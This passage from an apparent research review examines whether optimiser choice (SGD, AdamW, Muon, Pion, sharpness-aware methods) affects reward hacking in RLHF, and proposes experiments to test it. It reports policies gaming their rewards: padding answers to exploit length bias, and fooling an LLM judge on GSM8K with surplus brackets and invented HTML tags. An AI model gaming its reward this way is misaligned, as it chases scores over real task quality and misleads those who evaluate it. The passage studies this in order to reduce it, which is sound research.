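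Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Empirical Study on Optimizer Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2022) compared adaptive optimisers such as Adam with non-adaptive ones such as SGD after an extensive search over settings. Among models that performed equally well on familiar data, those trained with non-adaptive optimisers did better on unfamiliar data in 11 of 12 tasks.

### Strong features first, or all together

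Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) offer an explanation for such disagreements in *To Use or not to Use Muon*. They start from a deep linear network, $\hat{y} = VUx$, which multiplies its input by two weight matrices in turn. Because the network has no nonlinearity, its training can be solved exactly if we assume that the inputs are uncorrelated with equal variance, and that the weights start close to zero and already line up with the directions in the data.

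The relation between inputs and targets then splits into separate directions, each with its own strength $s$. Let $u$ and $v$ be how far the two layers have learned one of these directions. Their product $\sigma = uv$ is what the network as a whole has learned, and it should end at $s$. For squared error, gradient descent with very small steps gives

$$\dot u = v\,(s - uv), \qquad \dot v = u\,(s - uv)$$

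where the dot means the rate of change. Each layer's progress depends on the other layer and on the remaining error. If the layers start equal, they stay equal, and

$$\dot\sigma = 2\sigma\,(s - \sigma)$$

While $\sigma$ is tiny, it grows exponentially at a rate of $2s$. A direction three times as strong grows at three times the rate, so the model can learn it almost completely before the weaker one has grown noticeably.

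Dragutinović and colleagues then analyse spectral gradient descent, a simplified Muon with no momentum and an exact decomposition. It replaces the strength of every direction in the gradient with 1 for as long as any error remains there. Both layers then grow at a constant rate, $u = v = t$, and

$$\sigma(t) = \min(t^2, s)$$

Every direction now grows at the same speed, and the weak ones finish first because they have less far to grow. The table applies both formulas to two directions with strengths 3 and 1, starting gradient descent at $\sigma = 0.001$. The two methods' time units are not comparable.

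| Method | Time | Strong direction (target 3) | Weak direction (target 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 1 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| | 2 | 2.95 | 0.05 |
| | 4 | 3.00 | 0.75 |
| Spectral gradient descent | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| | 2 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

In this model, both methods end at the same function. The optimiser changes the order of learning, so it affects the result only if training stops early. The final function can differ only if the data allows several solutions, as in a second linear task. The network had to learn one simple mapping between seven input sources and seven output sources, but saw only 14 of the 49 combinations in training. SGD and spectral gradient descent both fitted those 14 perfectly. SGD's solution also worked on the unseen combinations, while the spectral solution had largely memorised the training pairs.

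To test the effect of a misleading cue, they trained a small convolutional network on MNIST images in which the position of one extra pixel gave away the digit. They tuned the learning rate for each optimiser and then varied the pixel's brightness. When the training pixel was faint, SGD reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on images without the pixel, but Muon overtook it as the pixel grew brighter. The explanation is the same as for the linear network. SGD learns the stronger feature first, which is the digit's shape when the pixel is faint and the pixel when it is bright, while Muon learns both together.

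At the default brightness, where SGD was still ahead, each network was also tested on digits with the wrong pixel. By the end of training, the SGD network more often classified these images by the digit, while the Muon network more often classified them by the pixel. The dependence on brightness also held for both Adam and Muon when only 90% or 95% of the training images had the pixel.

The peak accuracies somewhat overstate every optimiser's performance, because finding the peak requires test images without the cue. A developer who had such a test for a reward model could use it to choose a checkpoint. In another check, more directly relevant to reward models, a linear classifier fitted to the last hidden layer could recover both the digit and the pixel, whether SGD or Muon had trained the network. Both features were therefore present under either optimiser, and the choice of optimiser changed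 how much the output depended on each.

So the MNIST results are consistent with each other if the coloured patch was a strong cue and the faint pixel a weak one. The hypothesis can't be used to predict which optimiser is safer for a reward model until someone establishes whether length is a stronger or weaker feature than correctness in the preference data.

### Similar error, different predictions

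The most careful evidence that the choice of optimiser affects which of several equally accurate models training produces comes from finance. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the next day's volatility of S&P 500 stocks from the previous 100 days. They combined four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each of the 12 combinations, and trained each combination 13 times. They compared the results on 564,795 held-out observations.

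The combinations had similar average errors. Only 7 of the 66 pairs showed a statistically clear difference, though some of the other 59 may also differ, because some combinations varied a lot between runs. A direct test of equivalence found that 31 of the 66 pairs had average errors within 0.005 of each other, compared with a typical error of about 0.58.

Models trained with different optimisers differed more in their predictions than in the size of their errors. To rule out luck in the starting weights, Cortesi and colleagues retrained every combination from three shared starting points, with the data in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, predictions differed 1.3 to 7.8 times as much between optimisers as between repeated runs of one optimiser. The predictions differed by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the sizes of the two models' errors differed by less than 0.7%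 of it.

These differences affected decisions based on the forecasts. Portfolios built using two of the simplest networks had almost the same risk-adjusted returns before costs (0.420 and 0.411), but one replaced 16.3% of its holdings a day and the other 10.5%. Something similar could happen with reward models that have the same held-out accuracy, since training pushes a policy towards the responses its reward model scores highest, and those may be the responses on which the models disagree.

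There are two reasons for caution. First, the tuned recipes differed in more than their optimisers. For example, the simplest network used a weight decay of 0.91 with Muon and 0.01 with Adam. Second, the only exception among the 12 comparisons was Adam against Muon on a transformer, the architecture that language models use, and this comparison is the closest to the choice most developers of reward models face.

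### What may not carry over to a pretrained model

The theories of simplicity bias describe networks that start with almost no features. A reward model starts from a language model that already represents length, tone and a good deal about correctness, and fine-tuning mostly adjusts how these affect the score. Pretraining may therefore have already determined much of what the theories attribute to the optimiser. The new output head is closest to the networks the theories describe, but AdamW normally trains this layer even in a "Muon" reward model, so switching from AdamW to Muon would not change its optimiser.

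The closest evidence comes from Vasudeva and colleagues, who fine-tuned pretrained models to classify images or text. In each dataset, a cue usually agrees with the label but sometimes points to the wrong one. "Worst group" is the model's accuracy on the combination of cue and label where that accuracy is lowest.

| Dataset | Misleading cue | Average accuracy, SGD / Adam | Worst group, SGD / Adam |
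|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds (images) | Background | 85.7 / 86.3 | 72.0 / 73.4 |
| CelebA (images) | Gender | 93.7 / 94.1 | 67.6 / 68.2 |
| MultiNLI (text) | Negation words | 80.2 / 81.8 | 54.4 / 67.2 |
| CivilComments (text) | Mentions of demographic groups | 73.0 / 83.7 | 43.7 / 69.6 |

The gaps are smaller than the variation between runs on the image datasets but large on the text datasets, where the model was BERT, an older and much smaller language model. The MultiNLI result is more interesting for reward models, because the optimisers differed by under 2 points in average accuracy but by nearly 13 in the worst group. On CivilComments, SGD may simply have trained a worse classifier. Vasudeva and colleagues tried only one learning rate for SGD on the text datasets, and better tuning might narrow both gaps. They also chose checkpoints by worst-group accuracy, which a developer can do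 only after identifying and labelling the misleading cue.

The advantage that Dragutinović and colleagues found for SGD also depends on the architecture and the loss. They trained a two-layer transformer to count around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of various sizes. The SGD version generalised to a step it had never seen, while the Muon, Adam and AdamW versions did not. But SGD failed too when they added layer normalisation or the usual feed-forward layers, or replaced squared error with cross-entropy. Modern language models have layer normalisation and feed-forward layers, and the Bradley-Terry loss is a form of cross-entropy.

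Most developers would realistically choose between AdamW and Muon, but the theory gives more reason to expect a difference between SGD and either of them than between the two. Both depart from gradient descent in the same direction, and in one simplified linear network a sign-based version of Adam learns exactly as spectral gradient descent does. AdamW and Muon can still differ when important features are spread across many weights, as in the rotated gradient from the discussion of update rules.

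### What researchers have changed instead

No published experiment appears to have compared optimisers for this purpose, or tested whether sharpness-aware minimisation makes language reward models harder to hack. Researchers who want more robust reward models have instead worked on the data, the loss or the finished model.

- **Data.** Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add pairs of equally good responses to the training set, which gives a model less reason to score an irrelevant feature. Carefully chosen ties reduced reliance on such features about as much as a larger number picked at random.
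- **Loss.** *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment* (2025) adds a penalty for abnormally large scores. This raised accuracy on difficult comparisons by over 5%. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) uses a different constraint and reports a weaker correlation between score and length than its unconstrained counterparts have.
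- **Finished model.** *HARVE* (2026) finds internal directions associated with hacked responses and removes them from the output head's weights, with no further training. Across eight reward models, this made them harder to fool and preserved their general ability.

The last two results show that a reward model's reliance on exploitable cues can change without new preference data, as the hypothesis requires, but they don't show that an optimiser can change it. They also provide a baseline, because an optimiser that reduced length bias slightly would be of little use to a developer who could reduce it more with a penalty or by editing the head.

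A model is sharp if its loss rises steeply when its weights change slightly. The closest work on sharpness, *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026), trains image generators on gradients from a flattened version of the reward model and reports less reward hacking. The method smooths the reward while the generator trains, so it does not test whether the optimiser used to train the reward model matters. It also uses the reward model's gradients directly, whereas PPO and GRPO use only the scores.

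Sharpness alone would not show which optimiser's reward model generalises better. *Muon Operates Beyond the Edge of Stability* (2026) found that sharper networks generalised worse when trained with the same optimiser, but that this did not hold across optimisers. At a fixed learning rate, Muon's networks were less than half as sharp as those from SGD and Adam. With a learning-rate schedule, Muon's networks were the sharpest of the three, yet a version of Muon still had the highest validation accuracy.

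### Predictions for a reward model

The difference the hypothesis predicts could easily fail to show up in ordinary accuracy. Suppose, as a made-up example, that the longer answer is better in 80% of held-out pairs.

| | Longer answer is better (80% of pairs) | Shorter answer is better (20%) | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model A | 84% | 34% | 74% |
| Reward model B | 79% | 54% | 74% |

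The two models tie overall, but A is wrong about most pairs in which length and correctness conflict. A policy trained against A could gain more reward by padding its answers. An experimenter should therefore train the reward models to similar held-out loss and compare them on pairs where length and correctness conflict, such as a short correct answer and a long one with a factual mistake.

Existing work offers ways to build these probes. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) compares the scores of rewrites with the same content but different lengths. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) has a language model rewrite a response as a vague overview, then rewrite the overview as a specific answer of roughly equal length, so that a preference for vagueness can't be confused with one for length. *HARVE* supplies 1,203 matched pairs of good and hacked responses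 covering 13 hacking patterns. Varied probes matter because an optimiser that reduces length bias might increase another bias.

Simplicity bias also makes a riskier prediction, that the better optimiser should change with the strength of the cue. If the output head starts at zero, its first gradient under the Bradley-Terry loss is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(x, y_w) - \phi(x, y_l)\big]$$

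where $\phi$ stands for the features in the last hidden layer. An experimenter can compute this average before training and see whether preferred answers stand out more in length or in correctness. If length is stronger, SGD should produce the more length-biased reward model, and if correctness is stronger, the less biased one. This is only a rough guide, since the hidden layers change during training too.

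A cleaner test would control the strength of the cue by padding preferred answers in the training data by different amounts and training reward models with each optimiser at every amount of padding. The optimisers' curves of accuracy on conflicting pairs should cross, as they did when the pixel grew brighter. If one optimiser's models were more accurate at every amount, that optimiser might just have trained better models, and simplicity bias would not be needed to explain the result.

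Evaluating checkpoints during training would test the predicted order of learning. SGD-trained models should learn the stronger feature well before the weaker one, while Muon-trained models should improve on both together. Balancing the data so that length no longer predicts preference should also shrink the gap between optimisers, because then only one of the two features lowers the loss.

To check whether optimisers change reward models in ways that the probes don't cover, an experimenter can borrow a ratio from Cortesi and colleagues:

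$$R = \frac{C_{AB}}{\tfrac{1}{2}(W_A + W_B)}$$

Here $C_{AB}$ is the typical distance between the predictions of a model trained with optimiser A and one trained with B, and $W_A$ and $W_B$ are the distances between repeated runs of the same optimiser. For reward models, the predictions should be score differences within each pair, put on a common scale. A ratio near 1 would mean changing the optimiser matters no more than changing the seed. A ratio well above 1 with equal results on every probe would mean the models differ in some way nobody has yet identified.

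None of these measurements alone would establish reward hacking. The final prediction is that a policy trained against the more length-biased reward model, or best-of-n sampling using its scores, will produce longer answers for the same true reward. If the reward models differ on the probes but the policies are equally hacked, the optimiser has changed an error that those policies did not exploit.

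## Why the policy's optimiser could matter

When the reward model is frozen, the policy's optimiser can affect only which of the reward model's errors the policy finds, how soon it finds them and how far it exploits them. Published work suggests three ways this could happen. An optimiser may lead the policy to flat regions, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. It may change a small or large share of the weights. It may also amplify gradient noise. Only the researchers who studied flatness measured reward hacking. Those who studied changed weights and noise measured accuracy on problems with checkable answers, so anything their results imply about hacking is a prediction.

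### Two runs with the same ideal policy

Real RLHF runs stop before they reach the optimal policy for the KL-penalised objective, so their results depend on the path of training. An experiment by Ackermann and colleagues shows how much that path can matter. They trained a 1B Pythia model to summarise Reddit posts, and used a larger "gold" reward model both to label preferences and to measure true reward. One run used an ordinary KL penalty, while the other used reference resets, which replaced the penalty's reference model with the current policy every 200 steps.

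If every round between resets reached its ideal policy, the policy after $k$ rounds would be

$$\pi_k(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\big(k\, r(x, y)/\beta\big)$$

A single run with a penalty of $\beta/k$ has the same ideal, so five rounds at $\beta = 0.3$ should end where one long run at $\beta = 0.06$ does. In the experiment, the two runs had similar proxy rewards at the predicted point, but the run with resets had a significantly higher gold score. Both started from the same model, so the ordinary run had hacked more by the equal-proxy comparison.

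Resets raised this model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%. Of the three other models, two gained 8 and 16 points, and the third, which already won 82.5% of comparisons, did not improve. No fixed penalty matched the resets, and lowering the penalty in stages closed only part of the gap.

Ackermann and colleagues explain the gain by the size of the gradient. The gradient jumped after each reset, then shrank once the reward levelled off, and the policy's sharpness fell as it shrank. They estimated sharpness by perturbing the weights in 32 random ways and recording the largest drop in reward. The reward model's loss on the policy's current responses also fell, so the proxy had become more accurate for the responses it was scoring.

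As Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge, each reset also ties the policy to a region where the previous round had just done well. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the path of training affects hacking, but weaker evidence that flatness is the reason.

### From a flat maximum to an accurate reward

Their theoretical argument for flatness treats each response as a point in a continuous space. The policy draws responses from a Gaussian distribution with a fixed spread and a centre set by the weights. The proxy's slope changes by at most $B$ per unit of distance. The true reward is Lipschitz, meaning that two responses a distance $\delta$ apart differ in true reward by at most $L\delta$.

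Suppose training ends at a flat maximum, where small changes to the weights lower the expected proxy reward by at most $h$. Changing the weights moves the centre of the distribution, so the expected reward is also flat around the central response, out to some distance $D$. This limits the proxy's slope at the centre to

$$G = \frac{h}{D} + \frac{B D}{2} + B\,\mathbb{E}\|Z\|$$

where $Z$ is the random deviation of a response from the centre.

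Now take two responses within $\delta$ of each other whose proxy scores differ by more than $K$. Somewhere between them the slope must exceed $K/\delta$. The slope is at most $G$ at the centre and rises by at most $B$ per unit of distance, so both responses cannot lie within

$$r = \frac{1}{B}\left(\frac{K}{\delta} - G\right)$$

of the centre. At least one must lie further out, and the probability $P$ of drawing such a pair is therefore at most $2\,\Pr(\|Z\| > r)$. Ackermann and colleagues call a policy pairwise robust when this probability is low. A flatter maximum has a smaller $G$, which makes $r$ larger and such pairs rarer.

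Every such pair is a mistake by the reward model if $K$ is greater than $L\delta$, because the true rewards cannot differ by that much. The mistakes raise the model's Bradley-Terry loss above the best possible loss by at least

$$2\,\big(\sigma(K) - \sigma(L\delta)\big)^2\, P$$

For example, if similar responses differ by at most 0.5 points in true reward but by more than 3 points in proxy reward, the squared term is about 0.11. The excess loss is then at least 0.02 if a tenth of all pairs are like this, and at least 0.11 if half are. For comparison, a reward model that guesses at random has a loss of 0.69.

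The argument has two weak points. The first is that text is not continuous. Two solutions to a mathematics problem can differ by a single digit, yet only one is right, so the true reward can change sharply between nearly identical answers. Ackermann and colleagues accept this and suggest measuring distance by meaning, perhaps in the model's hidden layers, but they have no proof for language models.

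The other is that the final formula sets a minimum for the reward model's error, not a maximum. Flatness removes pairs of similar responses with very different scores, but a reward model can be wrong without any such pairs. For example, a reward model that adds a point for every hundred words of padding has a gentle slope everywhere, but a policy can still hack it. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favour flat but incorrect maxima, and even cause reward hacking if the proxy has them, though they did not observe this in their experiments. Length bias seems a natural place to look for it.

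A thoroughly hacked policy can also have a very small gradient, so a small gradient is not a reliable sign of safety. In their variant of GRPO, if all eight responses to a prompt use the same trick and receive the same score, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the gradient.

### What gradient regularisation did to hacking

Ackermann and colleagues tested flatness more directly with gradient regularisation. If $\mathcal{L}(w)$ is the loss that the policy minimises, each step computes one gradient at the current weights and another a tiny distance away, then combines them:

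$$g = \nabla \mathcal{L}(w), \qquad g' = \nabla \mathcal{L}(w + \varepsilon g), \qquad g_{\mathrm{reg}} = g + \gamma\, \frac{g' - g}{\varepsilon}$$

The added term approximates the gradient of a penalty on the gradient's squared norm. The penalty's weight is set by $\gamma$, and $\varepsilon$ was 0.001. Adam then uses $g_{\mathrm{reg}}$ as it would any other gradient.

The clearest test of hacking used GSM8K, a set of school-level mathematics problems. A small language model judged each answer after being given the correct solution, and its score was the main part of the proxy reward. The true reward was accuracy on held-out problems. The table also includes runs in which a fixed rule replaced the judge, and runs on AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, where the proxy was a reward model.

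| Task and policy size | True reward measured by | No regularisation | KL penalty | Gradient regularisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K with judge, 0.5B | Accuracy | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| GSM8K with judge, 1.5B | Accuracy | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| GSM8K with rule, 0.5B | Accuracy | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| AlpacaFarm, 3B | Win rate | 44.2% | 52.8% | 59.2% |

The 0.5B results on GSM8K are averages over three seeds, with standard deviations of at most 3.8 points. Without regularisation, the judge's scores for the 0.5B policy rose steeply, while the policy's accuracy peaked early. The policy learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and invented HTML tags, and the gradient grew as it began to do so. The 1.5B policy started at 37.5% accuracy, so it lost nearly all of its ability to answer correctly in this test when trained without regularisation.

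Comparing the judge and rule rows helps show whether gradient regularisation reduced hacking or just improved training in general. It raised the 0.5B policy's accuracy by 20 points with the judge but only 4 with the rule, so most of the benefit appeared where the reward was easy to exploit.

On AlpacaFarm, GPT-4.1 Nano provided the preferences used to train the reward model and also judged the final policies. Ackermann and colleagues stopped these runs early based on the win rate during training, so the figures show how good each policy became before any serious decline, not how badly it would eventually have hacked the reward. They repeated the whole pipeline three times at 1.5B parameters, and gradient regularisation came first twice. In the third repeat, which had the most accurate reward model, reference resets won by 42.4% to 40.2%. This fits the idea that avoiding sharp regions helps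 most when the reward model is inaccurate.

The size of the benefit is less certain than the table suggests. The regularised policies trained at a learning rate of $5 \times 10^{-6}$ and the others at $3 \times 10^{-6}$, with each method's rate chosen by a search. On GSM8K, the strength of the KL penalty was carried over from other experiments, so a tuned penalty might do better. In a separate check on summaries, computing the second gradient from fresh responses, as the theory requires, gave a win rate of 49.3%, while reusing the old ones gave 58.4%. At a weaker setting, fresh responses did better, with 53.0% against 48.7%. Each figure comes from one seed, and such large swings make it hard to be sure that the method works for the reason the theory gives.

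Ackermann and colleagues also describe a milder effect on harder mathematics problems with a rule-based reward. Without regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group of questions fell from 15.2% at step 250 to 14.3% at step 1,000, while accuracy on the easiest group rose slightly. With regularisation, accuracy on the hardest group rose from 15.4% to 16.2%. They regard the focus on easy questions as a form of hacking, but uneven learning seems a better description, because a correct answer to an easy question still earns true reward.

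### Could an ordinary optimiser do the same?

The optimiser could matter because it affects which valleys of the loss training can settle in. Near the bottom of a valley, the loss in one weight is roughly $hw^2/2$, where $w$ is the weight's distance from the bottom and $h$ now stands for the curvature. Gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ multiplies $w$ by $1 - \eta h$ at each step, so it settles only if $\eta h$ is below 2. At a learning rate of 0.001, it cannot settle in a valley whose curvature exceeds 2,000.

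Gradient regularisation turns the gradient $hw$ into $hw(1 + \gamma h)$, where $h$ is the curvature. With $\gamma = 0.001$, the highest curvature at which training can settle falls from 2,000 to 1,000. Doubling the learning rate without regularisation would have the same effect on this limit, so an optimiser's ordinary settings can act like a deliberate penalty. AdamW and Muon rescale the gradient before taking a step, so they can settle in valleys that SGD would leave, and leave valleys where SGD would settle.

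Ackermann and colleagues trained every policy in their comparisons with Adam, so their result doesn't show how SGD, AdamW and Muon differ in their effect on reward hacking. Applying it to a choice between standard optimisers would require evidence that they lead policies to regions of different flatness, and that the difference is large enough to affect hacking. The experiments establish neither. Many policies may also stop training before flatness becomes a constraint, since the gradient in the reset experiment shrank only after the reward had levelled off.

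By the same arithmetic, a higher learning rate should also protect against sharp exploits. But in the Pythia experiments described earlier, only the higher learning rate led to over-optimisation. Larger steps also take the policy further in the same time, and in those runs that seems to have mattered more than any gain in flatness.

Despite these limits, the work on gradient regularisation and the workshop study of sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) appear to be the closest published evidence on the policy's optimiser. With particular settings, SAM is itself a form of gradient regularisation.

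Results from image generators provide some further support for the flatness account. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* defines sharpness by the image instead of the weights, as the largest drop in reward that a small change to the image can cause. While a generator was being trained on one reward model, sharpness correlated at −0.80 and −0.67 with the scores from two other reward models, which stood in for human preference. The researchers could measure hacking with these scores, since the training reward could rise while they fell. But sharpness and hacking can both increase over a training run without one causing the other.

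A flatness method can also backfire if it treats good and bad responses alike. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization*, Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026) studied a method that trains a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model, and can accidentally make preferred answers less likely. They analysed a simplified classifier and found that SAM reduces this problem only if its perturbation changes sign for rejected answers, and that the usual sign makes it worse. They measured answer probabilities and general performance, not reward hacking. Ackermann and colleagues say that the problem does not occur in methods like GRPO.

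### Changing few weights or many

SGD and AdamW can produce equally accurate policies through very different changes to the weights. Mukherjee and colleagues trained Qwen3 and Llama models with each optimiser on problems with checkable answers. They counted a weight as changed if its final value differed from its starting value by more than 0.00001. They also measured the effective rank of the total change to each matrix, which is the number of singular directions needed to account for 99% of the change's squared size. The table gives their results for mathematics training with GRPO, with the effective rank as printed in the paper.

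| | AdamW | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B: weights changed | 8.7% | 0.01% |
| Qwen3-8B: effective rank | 88.5 | 26.1 |
| Qwen3-8B: average accuracy | 69.5% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B: weights changed | 8.9% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3-1.7B: effective rank | 87.8 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B: average accuracy | 58.2% | 56.8% |

The half-point gap in accuracy for the larger model means little, because two of the six tests behind the average contain only 30 problems each. But the optimisers' accuracy also stayed close under PPO and in a longer run of 500 steps, and SGD did better on coding. The PPO comparison changed the critic's optimiser as well as the policy's, and AdamW changed 61% of the critic's weights while SGD changed only 8%.

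Rounding explains why so many weights did not change at all. The models used the bf16 format, which stores only about two or three significant decimal digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so a change smaller than half that gap can disappear in rounding. At the learning rate Mukherjee and colleagues used, AdamW moves a weight by roughly 0.000001 per step. A weight of 0.02 would have to move in the same direction for about 60 steps before its stored value changed.

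SGD's changes were usually smaller still. Mukherjee and colleagues conjecture that AdamW's division by gradient size enlarges small updates enough that rounding does not erase them. Results from two other optimisers support this. RMSProp, which also divides by gradient size, changed 13.5% of the larger model's weights, while SGD with momentum, which does not, changed 0.01%.

However, the recipes differed in step size as well as in whether they adapted it to each weight. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated the learning rate AdamW effectively applied to each weight, and most values lay between 1 and 10. SGD's rate was 0.1, so it moved a typical weight 10 to 100 times less. SGD reached a comparable reward at a rate of 1, and a comparison at that setting would better show how much of the difference in changed weights comes from the update rule.

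None of these experiments measured reward hacking. The rewards came from rules that check answers, which Mukherjee and colleagues describe as less prone to hacking than a reward model. Equal accuracy on such tasks does not show that policies trained with the two optimisers would exploit a flawed reward equally.

Sparse changes could plausibly reduce hacking or increase it. In favour of SGD, a policy that keeps nearly all its original weights may also keep more of its original behaviour, and so continue to produce responses that the reward model scores accurately. Mukherjee and colleagues make the related suggestion that sparse changes may help explain why RL makes models forget less than other kinds of fine-tuning do.

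However, 0.01% of an 8-billion-parameter model is still about 800,000 weights. If changing that many is enough to improve at competition mathematics, it is probably enough to learn to write longer answers. A general habit such as padding might need changes in far fewer directions than a real skill, in which case restricting the policy to low-rank changes would limit the skill more than the hack. The number of changed weights is also a poor measure of how much the policy's behaviour has changed, because a small change to an influential weight can affect every response.

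### Amplifying the noise

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of two sizes on two sets of mathematics problems, using GRPO and a close variant of it. In all eight combinations, accuracy rose with AdamW but stayed near zero with Muon, often below the starting model's accuracy.

They blame the low ratio of signal to noise in the gradient $G$, which they define as

$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\|\mathbb{E}[G]\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|G - \mathbb{E}[G]\|^2}$$

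The ratio divides the squared size of the average gradient by how widely individual gradients scatter around that average. When a model learns to imitate written answers, every token has its own target. In GRPO, all the tokens in a response share one reward, so the gradient contains much less information about which tokens were good. The measured ratio was lower for GRPO than for imitation throughout training.

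A hypothetical gradient shows why this could hurt Muon in particular. Suppose the real signal lies in one direction with a strength of 10, and noise fills 99 other directions with a strength of 1 each. SGD keeps these strengths, so the signal makes up $100/199$, or about half, of the squared size of its step. Muon sets all 100 strengths to 1, which reduces the signal's share to 1%.

Muon also averages gradients over time, which should cancel some of the noise, but a measurement by Mukherjee and colleagues suggests that this may do little in RL. At step 50 of two AdamW runs, they compared each new gradient with the running average of earlier ones. On a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, the agreement was 0.997 for imitation and −0.007 for RL. They attribute the low agreement in RL to the policy's training data changing as it learns, but noise that overwhelms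 the signal would produce the same result.

Fan and colleagues' remedy, an optimiser called Pion, replaces Muon's polynomial with two others. In terms of a singular value $\sigma$, they are

$$f_1(\sigma) = 1.875\sigma - 1.25\sigma^3 + 0.375\sigma^5, \qquad f_2(\sigma) = 2.5\sigma^3 - 1.5\sigma^5$$

Pion first scales the matrix to a total size of 1, which turns the strengths in the example into 0.71 and 0.07. Two rounds of $f_1$ raise them to 1.00 and 0.25. Three rounds of $f_2$ then leave the strong direction at 1.00 and reduce the weak ones almost to zero, so nearly all of the step follows the signal.

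Pion learned faster than AdamW in all eight combinations. But besides using the filter, Pion also treated each attention head (a separate part of an attention layer) as its own matrix. Without this second change, Pion did worse than AdamW. Muon still did poorly when it treated the heads separately.

Fan and colleagues also tested the opposite filter, which removes strong directions and amplifies weak ones, and the policy's accuracy stayed at its starting level. This result supports the claim that the strong directions carry the signal, but it fits less well with the claim that amplified noise ruins the policy. After scaling, the squares of the singular values sum to 1, so at most three singular values can exceed the filter's cut-off of 0.5. The opposite filter therefore amplified nearly all the directions that Muon amplifies, without lowering accuracy. Either the starting accuracy was already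 too low to fall much, or noise in the weak directions is not the whole cause.

All three optimisers also used the same learning rate, $10^{-6}$, so the collapse may be specific to this setup rather than general to Muon. Muon has trained agents successfully at other learning rates.

Fan and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the collapse is not evidence of reward hacking. Their reward came from a program that checks answers, so a policy that answers nothing correctly loses proxy reward along with true reward.

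### Where the predictions conflict

The three explanations give different predictions about which optimiser should hack least, most clearly where noise is concerned. If amplified noise pushes the policy away from its starting model, the reward model should score its responses less accurately, which should lead to more hacking. But noise also keeps disturbing the weights, so the policy can only keep gains in reward that survive the disturbance, and sharp maxima do not survive it well. On the flatness account, an optimiser that amplifies noise could therefore protect against the kind of trick that fooled the judge on GSM8K.

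The predictions also depend on the exploit. Padding is common in a policy's responses from the start, and its reward rises gradually. The brackets and HTML tags that fooled the judge are probably rare at first, and their reward probably jumps once the policy finds the right pattern. The table gives the prediction that seems most natural for each exploit, comparing policies at equal proxy reward. No comparison of optimisers provides direct evidence for any of these predictions.

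| Explanation | Padded answers | Rare tricks that fool a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Flatness | Little difference, since the exploit is itself flat | Less hacking with whichever optimiser reaches flatter regions |
| Number and rank of changes | At least as much hacking with SGD as with AdamW, if padding needs few directions | Less hacking with SGD, if the trick needs many small changes |
| Noise | Less hacking with Muon than with SGD, if padding is the strongest direction in the gradient | More hacking with Muon, if the trick starts as a weak direction |

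The bottom row resembles the account of simplicity bias in reward models, in which a feature's strength determines which optimiser relies on it more. It also means that Pion could make hacking worse. A filter that keeps the strongest directions removes noise, but if the strongest direction is padding, the filter also removes much of what competes with padding.

A researcher could test the rank-based explanation without new training. They would take a policy that learned to hack under AdamW, compute the total change to each weight matrix, and keep only the few strongest singular directions of that change. If the policy still pads its answers but has lost what it learned about the task, low-rank changes don't protect against padding. If the padding disappears before the task learning does, SGD's low-rank changes look more promising.

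To test whether flatness explains differences in reward hacking, an experimenter could measure the sharpness of policies trained with SGD, AdamW and Muon at the same proxy reward, using random perturbations as Ackermann and colleagues did. If the sharper policy hacks more, the experimenter could retrain it with enough gradient regularisation to match the flatter policy's sharpness. If the gap in hacking then closes, that would support flatness as the cause, though regularisation might change other things too.

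Comparing Muon with Pion is a useful way to test the effect of noise, because the two can share every setting except the polynomial, provided both treat attention heads the same way. Sampling more responses per prompt would also reduce the noise without changing the optimiser. If Muon leads to more reward hacking than AdamW only because it amplifies noise, the gap should shrink as the number of responses grows.

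## Choosing a test bed and measuring reward hacking

Testing any of these predictions requires a true reward that can be computed for every response but that the policy never trains on. Experimenters commonly either use the scores of a large "gold" reward model or choose a task where a program can check exactly whether the policy did what it was asked. This choice determines which of the two gradient optimisers the experiment can test and what kinds of hacking it can detect.

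### A large reward model in place of people

Gao and colleagues introduced the gold-model setup in 2022 because human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed. Their gold model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model. The starting policy wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. Their table of settings lists Adam as the optimiser for both the reward models and the policies.

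For RL, the gold score followed the formula already given, $d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$ with $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. For best-of-n, it followed a slightly different one:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

The two constants have different values in each formula. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$. If $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, for example, the peak comes at a KL of 4, or about 150 samples. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. The RL formula cannot hold at the very start of training, because its slope there is infinite.

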